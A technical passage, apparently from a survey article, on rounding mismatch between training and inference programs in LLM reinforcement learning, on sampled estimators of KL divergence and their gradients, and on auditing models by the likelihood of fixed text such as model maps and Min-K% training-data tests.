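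The same lack of data affects these tokens as outputs. A model computes a token's logit by multiplying an internal summary of the context by a list of numbers specific to that token. When a different token comes next in the training text, the update to this list is proportional to the probability the model gave that list's token. If a token never comes next, the updates only push its logit down, and they fade as its probability falls, becoming almost zero at 10⁻⁹. Two tokens that never occur can therefore keep differences that come from their random starting values and have nothing to do with language. Fine-tuning can shift such tokens by accident, which is one reason junk appears in lists of the tokens that changed most.

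### Rounding error

Even a perfectly trained model would have slightly wrong logits, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that uses 8 bits for a number's scale and only 7 for its digits (Qi, Liu et al., 2025, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*). Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so between 16 and 32 the spacing is 16/128, or 0.125. If two tokens have logits of 20.05 and 20.07, these are rounded to 20 and 20.125. The difference between them grows from 0.02 to 0.125, which changes the ratio of the tokens' probabilities by 11%.

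The spacing between representable values grows with the size of the logit, so it is much finer for a tail token with a logit near 1 than for a top token with a logit near 20. But the top token's rounding error also affects the tail token's log probability, because softmax divides by a total that the top token dominates. An error of 0.05 in the top logit changes the log probability of every tail token by nearly 0.05.

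Errors also build up before the final logits, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even whole numbers. If a program adds 1 to 256 and rounds, it gets 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. If it adds the two ones first, it gets 258. Programs that run language models add long lists of numbers in different orders and round at different points, so the same model can produce different logits in each program. Storing the final logits in 32 bits removes the 0.125 spacing but not the errors from earlier layers.

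Reinforcement learning makes it possible to measure these errors, because developers usually generate text with a fast inference program and compute updates with a separate training program. Both programs run the same parameters, so the true log ratio of every token is zero and any other value is noise. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) published an early report of differences between the two programs' token probabilities, in a model with 32 billion parameters.

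### How far a logit error moves a log probability

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Tail*, derive a limit on this noise. They assume that each logit in the inference program differs from the one in the training program by an error e(x) of at most ε in either direction. From the softmax formula, raising a token's own logit by a small amount changes its log probability by (1 − p) times that amount, where p is the token's probability. Raising the logit of another token v changes it by −p(v) times that amount. For small errors, the total change is

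(1 − p) · e(x) − Σ p(v) · e(v)

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. The worst case is an error of +ε for the token itself and −ε for all the others, or the reverse. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the two parts are equal, and

|error in log p(x)| ≤ 2ε(1 − p)

The derivation is exact only for very small errors, because the probabilities change along with the logits. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version. The ratio of the two programs' probabilities for a token, minus one, equals (1 − p)(eᵈ − 1), where d is the difference in the token's log-odds, log p − log(1 − p). Logit errors of up to ε can make d as large as 2ε. The table shows the results for ε = 0.1.

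| Token's probability | Limit from 2ε(1 − p) | Exact worst case | Limit multiplied by p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.0022 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.182 | 0.018 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.0000000002 |

The approximation is good at this size, though the true error can slightly exceed the limit. With ε = 1, the approximation fails for near-certain tokens. At p = 0.99, for example, the limit is 0.02, but the exact worst-case error is 0.062.

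The limit supports a weaker conclusion than Li and colleagues' claim that the tail is especially vulnerable. It is 90 times larger at p = 0.1 than at p = 0.99, but only 11% larger at p = 10⁻⁹ than at p = 0.1. It therefore separates near-certain tokens from all others, but barely distinguishes a reasonable second choice from an extremely improbable token. It is also only an upper bound, so the typical error at p = 0.1 or p = 10⁻⁹ could be far smaller. Removing the extreme tail while keeping the token at p = 0.1 needs a different justification.

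Weighting by probability nearly eliminates a tail token's error, as the last column of the table shows. The most harmful errors then come from tokens with probabilities around one half.

### The claim of a systematic bias

Li and colleagues also argue that the inference program's probabilities for the tokens it draws will be too high on average. Errors may average out over the whole vocabulary, but an error that raises a token's probability also makes that token more likely to be drawn, so the drawn tokens tend to have errors of this kind.

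To estimate the size of this effect, they treat the errors as independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, with variance σ². Given that a token was drawn, the most likely error in its own logit is about +σ², with small negative errors elsewhere. The most likely value of the log ratio, inference over training, is approximately

σ² · [(1 − p)² + Σ p(v)²]

where the sum again runs over the other tokens, and p stands for both programs' probabilities because they are nearly equal. With σ = 0.1 in the 100,003-token example, the bias is 0.0014 for the most probable token, 0.013 for the third plausible token and 0.015 for a tail token. So this formula doesn't separate the tail from other uncertain tokens any better than the limit does.

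As Li and colleagues add, the biases accumulate over a long text, but tail tokens contribute little to the sum because the model rarely draws them. Under the example's assumptions, weighting each bias by the chance of drawing its token gives an average of 0.0046 per position. The tail supplies about 0.03% of that, so nearly all the accumulated bias comes from plausible tokens.

Tail tokens could matter more if their errors were larger than those of other tokens. Li and colleagues cite Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), a post on failed training runs with Qwen3-14B, as evidence that inference programs greatly overestimate the probabilities of rare tokens. The two works share several authors, so the post is not independent confirmation. The original post now carries a notice that its maintained version corrects several derivations and figure readings.

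### Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning

Li and colleagues propose a remedy, Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning, that removes the extreme tail from reinforcement learning. At each position, both programs keep only the tokens whose probability is at least e⁻¹³ (about 2.3 in a million) times that of the most probable token, then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. In the 100,003-token example, the cutoff would be 1.6 in a million, which would keep all three plausible tokens and remove the whole tail.

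They tested the method on Qwen3-14B-Base, training it on mathematics problems with responses of up to 16,384 tokens and measuring its score on AIME25, a set of competition problems. Without correction, the two programs' probabilities diverged and training collapsed early. Reweighting each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, with a cap on the ratio, left a large gap and a poor score. With pruning, the gap stayed stable and scores were significantly higher. Pruning worked best when combined with masked importance sampling, which discards data where the two probabilities differ too much. This combination scored 26.55% higher than the peak of the uncorrected run.

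This is good evidence that pruning can stabilize training, but it doesn't show that numerical error in the tail caused the instability. The headline figure compares two methods used together with a baseline run that collapsed. Pruning might also help for other reasons. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) finds that improbable tokens influence updates disproportionately because their gradients are large. The factor 1 − p appears there too, since it measures how strongly a drawn token's log probability responds to its own logit. This disproportionate influence would remain even with perfect arithmetic. A drawn tail token can also spoil the text after it. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on counts of five-word sequences, which produces nonsense once it draws a word from its hedge.

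Pruning can also lower the expected reward, though Li and colleagues consider this effect negligible. They prove that pruning changes the expected reward by at most the maximum reward times the length of the text in tokens times the largest probability removed in any context. In the 100,003-token example, pruning removes a probability of 0.0001. Over 16,384 tokens, the limit would be 1.6, which guarantees nothing because rewards range only from 0 to 1. The limit is informative only if pruning removes less than about 0.006% of the probability in every context. The actual change is probably much smaller than the limit, because the proof allows for every removed token to change the outcome.

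### Measurements of the mismatch

Independent experiments confirm that numerical differences between the training and inference programs can ruin a training run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares an ordinary inference program with one that reproduces the training program's probabilities exactly. With the ordinary program, the training reward of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With the matching program, it rose to 0.753.

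The exact program left the whole tail in place, so training doesn't need pruning to be stable. Other repairs also work without it:

- *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports identical probabilities on an 8-billion-parameter model, and better rewards in training, after its authors gave both programs the same low-level code.
- Qi and colleagues switched both programs from bfloat16 to FP16, a format with 10 bits for digits instead of 7. The mismatch over whole responses became about 24 times smaller. Training accuracy reached 99%, against 95% for the best correction they tried in bfloat16.
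- In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi and colleagues limited each update by its total variation or its KL divergence, which kept the mismatch low and brought rewards close to their maximum. The limit had to refer to the inference program's original probabilities. When the KL version used recomputed ones, the mismatch grew and training collapsed.

Some of the worst disagreements also involve plausible tokens, which are outside the vocabulary tail. In one sentence from the zero-mismatch study, the inference program's top choice after "The problem states" was "that", while the training program's was a colon and a line break. Qi and colleagues found that, before a collapse, one program could give a token a probability near 1 while the other gave it one near 0.

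Yu and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of the errors themselves. They ran two Qwen1.5 models in two programs, both in bfloat16, and compared the log probabilities of the 256 most probable tokens at 6,000 positions. One was a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The other was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks.

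| Difference in log probability | Dense | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 1,521,672 | 1,457,477 |
| Median | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Standard deviation | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| Share larger than 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Largest | 1.00 | 10.47 |

Assuming a small, fixed ε is thus reasonable for the dense model but not for the mixture of experts. In the mixture, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network, and the two programs sent a token to different sub-networks in an average of 3.7 of the 24 layers. But even at positions where they used the same sub-networks in every layer, the errors were three times as large as the dense model's, possibly because the sub-networks had differed earlier in the text.

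Yu and colleagues also checked whether errors depend on probability, using about 12 million sampled tokens from the mixture-of-experts model. The typical error varied between near-certain and uncertain tokens by a factor of only 1.8 in log-odds but about 320,000 in log probabilities, because the factor 1 − p shrinks the log-probability errors of near-certain tokens. This agrees with the limit from *Taming the Tail*.

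There was little sign of the predicted bias. With a standard deviation of 0.336, the formula gives a bias of roughly 0.1 for uncertain tokens, but the median error stayed within 0.006 of zero at every level of confidence. Real errors are not normally distributed and may not be independent, which could explain the difference. The extreme tail remains untested because the logit comparison stopped at the 256th token, and tokens with very low probabilities were too rare among the samples to affect a median.

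Corrections that mainly affect improbable tokens can even do harm. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed limit on the ratio between the programs' probabilities excludes too many low-probability tokens, because their ratios are naturally noisier. Yu and colleagues compared a fixed cap on the ratio with a cap that tightens as the token's probability rises. The two caps affected similar shares of tokens, 4.3% and 3.8%. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 31.0% with no correction, 8.9% with the fixed cap and 34.8% with the other cap. The affected tokens were mostly ordinary alternatives with probabilities well above e⁻¹³, so the result doesn't contradict Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning, but it suggests that too high a cutoff would discard useful information along with the noise.

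An auditor can measure numerical noise by running one model in two programs, or twice with different batch sizes, and computing the divergence between the results. If the dense model's errors were normally distributed and equally large across the vocabulary, the mean absolute log ratio between the two runs would be about 0.06, and the KL divergence would be at most about 0.003 nats. Rounding alone could explain a difference between two models that is no larger than this noise.

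## Estimating KL divergence from sampled tokens

A KL divergence measured on generated text also contains sampling error, which is often much larger than rounding error. Computing the exact divergence at one position requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Most software records only the log probabilities of the sampled token and estimates the divergence from those.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, gives three reasons to estimate the divergence from samples instead of computing it exactly. The exact sum may need too much computation or memory, there may be no formula for it, and code is simpler if it stores one number per token. Memory is often the main obstacle for language models. With Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,208 tokens, one model's log probabilities for a 16,384-token response take up about 17 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, whereas those of the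 drawn tokens alone need 66 kilobytes. *KDRL* (2025), which combines distillation with reinforcement learning, calls storing full distributions "prohibitive". Scoring only drawn tokens also helps when the two models run on different machines, because each machine then has to send only two numbers per token: the token's logit and the logarithm of the softmax denominator (Amos, 2026, *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*).

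### Three estimators

Draw a token x from the audited model p, and let r = q(x)/p(x). Schulman's post compares three ways to estimate KL(p‖q) from r (he draws from q instead, so his p and q are swapped):

- k1 = −log r
- k2 = ½(log r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 is just the log ratio. Its average over draws from p is KL(p‖q) by definition, so it is unbiased. But k1 is negative whenever q gives the token a higher probability than p does, and the average of a small sample can be negative too, although the true divergence can't be. Replacing negative averages with zero would make the estimate too high on average.

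k2 is never negative, but it is biased. It works when the models are close, because KL(p‖q) is then approximately half the average squared log ratio.

k3 adds r − 1 to k1. The average of r over draws from p is Σ p(x) · q(x)/p(x), which is the sum of q's probabilities, or 1. The added term therefore averages zero and leaves the estimate unbiased. Statisticians call such a term a control variate. It reduces the variance when it offsets the fluctuations in k1, and here it is positive exactly when k1 is negative. Because log r is never greater than r − 1, k3 is never negative.

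Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The first two rows below are his results, and the third comes from the exact formulas for normal distributions. The estimators' bias and standard deviation (SD) are relative to the true divergence. k1 and k3 have no bias.

| Distance between means | True KL | SD of k1 | Bias of k2 | SD of k2 | SD of k3 |
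|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 20 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.67 | 2.25 | 3.3 | 20 |

For the closest pair, reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value takes about 40,000 draws with k1 and about 200 with k3. Schulman concluded from his two cases that k3 appeared to be "strictly better" than k2. The third row shows that this holds only when the models are close. For normal distributions like these, k3 has lower variance than k1 only when the divergence is below about 0.63 nats.

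### How one rare token ruins k3

Suppose p gives a token a probability of one in a million, while q gives it 0.01 and scales the probabilities of all other tokens down in proportion. The true KL(p‖q) is 0.0100 nats. For the rare token, r is 10,000 and k3 is about 9,990. For every other token, k3 is 0.00005.

The k3 estimator is unbiased, but no sample of 10,000 draws produces an estimate close to the true divergence. There is a 99% chance that the rare token never appears, and the average of k3 is then 0.00005, about 200 times too small. In the other 1% of samples, the token usually appears once and adds about 1 nat, making the average about 100 times too large.

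k1 has no such problem. It is 0.01005 for every ordinary token, so a sample without the rare token is off by only 0.1%. If the token does appear once, the average falls to 0.0091. The rare token adds about 100 to the variance of k3 per draw, but less than 0.0001 to the variance of k1. To bring k3's standard error down to 10% of the true divergence, an auditor would need about 100 million draws.

The opposite case is a token that the audited model emits but the reference model finds nearly impossible. The table compares the two.

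| | Dropped by p | New in p |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under p | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |
| Probability under q | 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ |
| k1 | −9.2 | 13.8 |
| k2 | 42 | 95 |
| k3 | 9,990 | 12.8 |
| Added to the variance of k1 | 0.00008 | 1.9 |
| Added to the variance of k2 | 0.002 | 91 |
| Added to the variance of k3 | 100 | 1.6 |

For the new token, r is almost zero, so k3 is almost equal to k1 minus 1 and the two estimators are about equally noisy. The token contributes 0.138 nats to the true divergence but 0.95 to the average of k2. A sample of 10,000 draws would include it about 100 times, enough to measure its contribution to within about 10%. A sample of 100 draws would miss it 37% of the time, and all three estimators would then be too low.

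When p is much smaller than q, a token adds about q²/p to the variance of k3, so most of the vocabulary tail is harmless. In the 100,003-token example, where the models' tail probabilities differ by at most a factor of ten, the standard deviation is 0.035 nats for k3 and 0.22 nats for k1. But a token with a probability of 10⁻¹² in p and 10⁻⁶ in q would add 1 to the variance of k3. A sample would almost never contain that token, so the standard error calculated from the sample wouldn't reflect this added variance. A small standard error is therefore weak evidence that k3 is accurate.

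Amini and colleagues analyse what happens if r − 1 has a weight other than 1. Schulman chose 1 because the best weight is hard to calculate. It follows from their formulas that the best weight is

[KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] / Var(r)

This is 0.87 in the 100,003-token example, so Schulman's choice is nearly optimal there. With the dropped token it is 0.0009, which makes the best estimator almost the same as k1.

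The choice of estimator matters even more for long texts. Software can compute k3 for each token and add up the results, or compute it once from the ratio of the whole text's probabilities. Both methods are unbiased, but the whole-text ratio is a product of token ratios and can become enormous. For a text of 200 positions that all resemble the 100,003-token example, the true divergence is 5.4 nats. The standard deviation of an estimate from a single text is 3.1 nats with k1, 0.5 with k3 computed per token, and about 510 with k3 computed on the whole text.

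### Exact sums at sampled positions

A model computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary before it draws a token, so scoring only the drawn token discards information. Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that uses all the probabilities. It draws a text from p, computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, and adds up the results. By the chain rule, the average of this sum over texts drawn from p is the KL divergence between the models' distributions over whole texts. The estimate is never negative because it is a sum of KL divergences, which are never negative.

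This is an example of Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its average given some of the available information. Let L be the log ratio of the token drawn at some position, and D the average of L given the text before it, which is the exact divergence there. The variance of L splits into two parts:

Var(L) = Var(D) + E[ Var(L | earlier text) ]

The last term can't be negative, so the variance of D is never larger than the variance of L. D removes all the noise from the choice of the token at that position.

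Amini and colleagues state the same guarantee for whole texts, but it is false in general. Their proof treats the positions as if they came from independent texts, but in a real text an early token affects the later divergences. Suppose p writes "stay here" or "go away" with equal probability. The reference model q starts with "stay" a quarter of the time and always continues with "here". Otherwise it starts with "go" and continues with "away" in a third of those cases. Each text then has a probability of one half under p and one quarter under q, so k1 is 0.693 for both and has zero variance. The exact sums are 0.144 for "stay here" and 1.242 for "go away". Their average is also 0.693, but their standard deviation is 0.55.

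In this example, the log ratio of the first word exactly cancels the divergence at the second. Real models are unlikely to show this pattern consistently, and exact sums did reduce the variance in an experiment by Amini and colleagues. Their reference model was a version of GPT-2 trained on movie reviews. The audited model was the same model after further training to write positive reviews. This training used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The researchers drew 4,000 texts for each of 512 prompts, which were 2 to 8 tokens long. The table shows the estimated divergence in nats, averaged over prompts, and its standard deviation.

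| Estimator | 1 text per prompt | 5 texts | 10 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k1 with the best weight on r − 1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 on whole texts | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact sums | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The exact sums had about half the variance of k1, so they needed about half as many texts for the same precision. k3 did far worse because the audited model occasionally wrote negative reviews that had been much more probable before the extra training. This problem was greatest for neutral and negative prompts.

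Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low average of 6.28 to numerical instability in computing r. The average could also be low because the sample lacked rare texts, since k3 is usually too low when the sample doesn't contain the tokens or texts that p has dropped. The experiment tests k3 in its most volatile form, and computing k3 per token would probably have worked better.

The exact sum adds little computation, since producing the logits already takes thousands of operations per vocabulary entry and the sum takes only a few more. If both models process the text at the same time, a program can discard the full distributions after each sum instead of storing them. If the models can't run together, summing over only the most probable tokens is a possible compromise, though it introduces its own errors.

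Exact sums remove the sampling noise from the next token, but the text before it is still randomly sampled. In the earlier example where p answers "yes" 99% of the time and "no" 1% of the time, the exact divergence at the first token is 0.637 nats. Suppose the models then agree after "yes" but differ by a total of 200 nats over a long text after "no". The true divergence is 2.637 nats, but a sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of containing none that begin with "no". In that case, every text would give 0.637 nats, and an auditor would see no variation between texts to suggest that anything was missing.

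### Tokens from another source

All of these estimators require text sampled from p at its ordinary probabilities. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, if the tokens come from any other source, the average of k3 is still non-negative but doesn't estimate KL divergence in either direction.

The table shows how large the errors can be for the first token of the "yes" and "no" example, where the true KL(p‖q) is 0.637. A temperature of 0.7 makes a model favour its probable tokens more strongly. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability is at least 95%, which here is "yes" alone.

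| Source of the tokens | Chance of "no" | Average k1 | Average k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.01 | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| An older version of p | 0.10 | 0.224 | 4.68 |
| p at temperature 0.7 | 0.0014 | 0.677 | 0.251 |
| p with top-p at 0.95 | 0 | 0.683 | 0.188 |
| q | 0.50 | −1.614 | 22.6 |

With tokens from q, the average of k1 is exactly −KL(q‖p), while the average of k3 has no useful meaning. Lower temperatures and top-p sampling have little effect on k1 here but reduce k3 by more than half, because they remove the rare draws that k3 depends on. An auditor can check a sample by comparing the averages of k1 and k3, which differ by the average of r − 1 and should be close. A large difference indicates either that the tokens came from the wrong source or that the sample is too small for k3.

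Exact sums are less sensitive to which model produced the texts, because they don't depend on which token the model drew at that position. But texts from the older version of p still have the wrong mix of contexts. If the models differ by 2 nats after "no", as in the original example, the true total is 0.657 nats, but the exact sums average 0.837 nats on texts from the older version.

The usual correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each token's value by the ratio of its probability under p to its probability under the model that drew it. When the tokens come from the older version of p, the weights are 1.1 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", and both averages return to 0.637. Importance weighting can't correct for top-p sampling, because tokens that never appear can't be reweighted. For whole texts, the weight is a product over all the tokens and is volatile in the same way as k3 on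 whole texts. Exact sums also need these weights to correct the mix of contexts.

Amini and colleagues found that popular reinforcement learning libraries weight each text correctly but multiply by the log ratio between the older model and q instead of between p and q. This makes the result too low by the divergence of p from its older version. In the example, it would be 0.566 instead of 0.637.

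Mismatched sources are normal in reinforcement learning on long tasks. Zhang (2026) explains in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that the programs that generate text keep using old checkpoints while training continues, and that the lag has no fixed limit when a task involves slow external tools. Sampling settings and numerical differences also change the probabilities, even when the parameters are identical. Zhang's method therefore stores the probabilities that the generating program used, including the effects of temperature and other settings. An auditor of stored text needs the same record to reconstruct the weights.

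*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes another remedy for top-p and top-k sampling. Its training system records which tokens the sampling rule removed at each position and removes the same tokens from the model being trained. Both versions of the model then choose from the same tokens, which makes the importance weights valid. In an audit, though, this could hide the change that matters. In the example, applying it to both p and q would leave only "yes", so the divergence would be zero.

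### Values and gradients in reinforcement learning

Developers who penalize KL divergence during training need its gradient, which is how the divergence changes as the model's parameters change. An accurate estimate of the divergence doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient. Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that differentiating a KL estimate usually gives the wrong gradient.

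The error arises because the parameters affect the divergence in two ways. They change the log ratio of each token, and they also change which tokens the model draws. Software that differentiates an average over drawn tokens treats the draws as fixed and misses the second effect. Write s for the gradient of log p(x). The correct gradient of KL(p‖q) at one position is the average of k1 · s. Differentiating the estimators gives

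- s for k1, which averages zero
- k1 · s for k2, which is correct
- (1 − r) · s for k3, which averages to the gradient of KL(q‖p), the opposite direction

Developers can instead subtract the estimate from the reward and treat the estimate as a fixed number, which reinforcement learning then multiplies by s. This gives the correct gradient for k1 but not for k2 or k3.

The next table applies both methods to the "yes" and "no" example and shows the gradient of the penalty with respect to the logit of "no". Training moves against the gradient, so a negative number means the penalty raises the probability of "no". This is the correct direction, because the reference model assigns "no" a probability of one half.

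| Estimator | Average value | Gradient in the loss | Gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KL(p‖q) | 0.637 | −0.045 | −0.045 |
| k1 | 0.637 | 0 | −0.045 |
| k2 | 0.307 | −0.045 | 0.073 |
| k3 | 0.637 | −0.49 | 0.44 |

k2 has the wrong value but the right gradient in the loss, while k3 has the right value but the wrong gradient in both places. In the loss, k3 pushes "no" back up about eleven times as strongly as the intended penalty would. In the reward, it pushes "no" further down. The model pays a penalty of 45 whenever it says "no", because k3 is large for tokens that p has dropped, and so it learns to say "no" even less often.

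Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with four strengths of penalty from 0.05 to 1. The results largely follow the theory:

- k3 in the reward led to a complete or partial collapse at every strength.
- k1 in the loss was unstable in several runs. Its gradient averages zero, so it adds noise without restraining the model.
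- k3 in the loss was stable, although it penalizes the other direction of the divergence.
- k1 in the reward was stable and gave the most accurate models.

At a penalty strength of 0.05, Qwen's scores with k1 in the reward were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests, and 19% higher on college science tests, than with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% in mathematics and 4% in science. The ranking was the same when the training text came from older versions of the model. In those runs, training without a penalty was unstable, and both stable methods prevented this.

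Shah and colleagues recommend unbiased gradients as the default. Their evidence against k3 in the reward is strong, but their comparison of the two stable methods is harder to interpret. The same nominal penalty strength restrains the model by different amounts, as the factor of eleven in the example shows, and weaker penalties generally produced better scores. k1 in the reward also penalizes each token for later divergence, whereas a loss computed token by token does not. Any of these differences could explain the better scores.

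They did not test k2, but other work supports it. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares all three estimators in the loss for diffusion language models, which don't have to generate tokens in order. Only k2 allowed stable and effective learning, while k3 caused sudden gradient spikes. That study applies the estimators to whole sequences, where r is especially volatile, so k3 would probably cause less trouble when applied token by token.

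*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same values and gradients for k1, k2 and k3. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes k3+, which combines k3's value with k2's gradient. It also notes that k2's gradient becomes biased when the tokens come from an older model, though usually less than the others.

DeepSeek-AI instead repairs k3 with an importance weight w, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older model that drew it. The weight depends on the current parameters, so the software differentiates it too. The gradient of w · k3 is then

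w · k3 · s + w · (1 − r) · s = w · k1 · s

The ratio r cancels, leaving the correct gradient for that position. Without the weight, tokens that are much less probable in the current model than in the reference model have unlimited influence on the update. For the dropped token with a probability of one in a million, the factor 1 − r is about −10,000, while k1 is −9.2. DeepSeek-AI reports that the resulting noise accumulates, lowers text quality and makes training unstable.

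Systems still differ in which estimator they use. According to Amos, Kimi k1.5 uses k2, while DeepSeekMath uses k3 in GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. StableReinforce penalizes the divergence from the generating model to the model in training, which it estimates with k1 by default. Differentiating either k1 or k3 gives the correct gradient in this direction because the tokens come from a distribution that the update doesn't change.

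Rounding can also ruin the estimates when the two models are nearly identical, as they are at the start of training. For a small log ratio d, k3 is about d²/2, but software computes it by subtracting much larger numbers. The error from rounding r can exceed k3 when d is below about 0.09 in bfloat16, or about 0.0003 at 32-bit precision. Amos avoids the subtraction by using a series expansion of k3 near zero, and computes the log ratio from differences between the models' logits instead of from separately rounded log probabilities. His tests measure only the arithmetic, not the effect on training, where the reward gradient may be much larger than the error.

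## Auditing models by the likelihood of fixed text

Sampled estimators need new text from the audited model. Many audits instead use fixed text, such as existing web pages, books or test questions. Each model processes the text once and computes the probability of every token. This takes little compute, and the text is the same for every model.

The drawback of fixed text is that it can contain tokens that neither model would write. When a model generates the text, the log ratio of a token with a probability of one in a billion enters the average only about once in a billion draws. But web pages contain many typing errors, serial numbers and garbled characters, and a log-likelihood gives each of these tokens the same weight as any other.

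Suppose a text has 100 tokens. The audited model p gives 99 of them a slightly higher probability than the reference model q does, with a log ratio of 0.05 each. The remaining token is a garbled character that is practically impossible under both models. Its probability is 10⁻¹³ under p and 10⁻⁹ under q, so its log ratio is −9.21. This outweighs the other 99 tokens, whose log ratios add up to 4.95. The total is −4.26 nats, which makes the text about 71 times as probable under q as under p.

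An auditor who can see both models' full distributions can avoid this distortion by using the text only as context. At each position, they ignore the token that comes next and compute the exact KL divergence over the vocabulary, which restores the probability weighting. Checks on quantized models usually work this way. Model maps, training-data tests and behavioural canaries instead score the tokens in the text.

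### Maps of models

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* scores whole texts, which are chunks of up to 1,024 bytes from the Pile, a public training dataset. A model's 10,000 scores form its log-likelihood vector. The method centres the vectors by subtracting each model's average, then each text's average across models. If d(x) is the difference between two models' log-likelihoods for text x, the distance between them on the map rests on the approximation

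2 · KL(p‖q) ≈ variance of d(x) over the texts

The approximation can be poor when the models are not close to the source of the texts. In the earlier "yes" and "no" example, half the variance is 0.10 if the answers come from p, where the true divergence is 0.637 nats, and 2.64 if they come from q, where the true divergence is 1.614 nats.

Variance squares each text's difference from the average, so extreme texts have a large effect. If d(x) has a standard deviation of 10 nats over 10,000 texts, the estimated KL is 50 nats. Adding one more text that differs from the average by 3,000 nats would raise the estimate to about 500 nats.

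The method therefore clips the scores by raising the lowest 2% to the 2nd-percentile value. *Likelihood Variance as Text Importance for Resampling Texts to Map Language Models* (2025) gives this threshold as −1,495.9 nats for 898 of the models and uses the same threshold for 120 models added later. Because the threshold is fixed, adding new models doesn't change the scores of the old ones.

The clipping applies to whole texts, so it limits the influence of texts that a model predicts badly throughout, but it would do nothing about the garbled character in the 100-token example. For a text of average length, the threshold is about 1.5 nats per byte. At four bytes per token, a text reaches it only if its tokens have a typical probability of about 0.2%. A text that would normally score −500 scores about −530 with one garbled character, and reaching the threshold would take around 50 tokens at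 −20 each.

A 9.21-nat difference on one text in 10,000 adds about 0.004 nats to the estimated KL, which is too little to matter for most pairs of models. The estimate for DeepSeek's 7B model and its chat version, for example, is 245 nats. The added amount would matter only for near-duplicates, such as Llama 3 8B and an apparent copy of it, whose estimated divergence is 0.003 nats.

Clipping also hides some real differences. If two models score −1,600 and −3,000 on a text, both scores become −1,495.9 and the models appear to agree. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) extends the maps to answers. It scores each answer with its prompt and with an empty prompt, then clips the lowest 2% of each set of scores. If both scores for an answer are clipped, their difference becomes a constant and no longer shows whether the prompt made the answer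 more likely.

The evidence that map distances track KL is fairly good, though not conclusive. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, a token-level form of the distance had a correlation of 0.893 with the exact KL, summed over the positions in each text. A comparison of 287 models found a correlation of 0.904, but it used the token-level distance in place of KL and left out the five models with the largest coordinates, which may be the models where extreme tokens matter most.

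### Tests for training data

A training-data test, or membership inference attack, is a method for inferring whether a model was trained on a particular text. Training on a text raises its likelihood, so the simplest test flags texts with a high average log probability. But some texts are easy to predict even when the model wasn't trained on them.

In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed Min-K% Prob, a score that averages the log probabilities of only the least likely k% of tokens, with k set to 20. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, while a text from the training data contains fewer. The score deliberately increases the influence of improbable tokens. If the 20 least likely tokens in a 100-token text have log probabilities near −5, replacing one of them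 with a garbled character at −30 lowers the Min-K% score by 1.25 nats but lowers the average over all tokens by only 0.25.

On WikiMIA, a benchmark that Shi and colleagues built from Wikipedia articles, the score's average AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the text's overall likelihood. The AUC is the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

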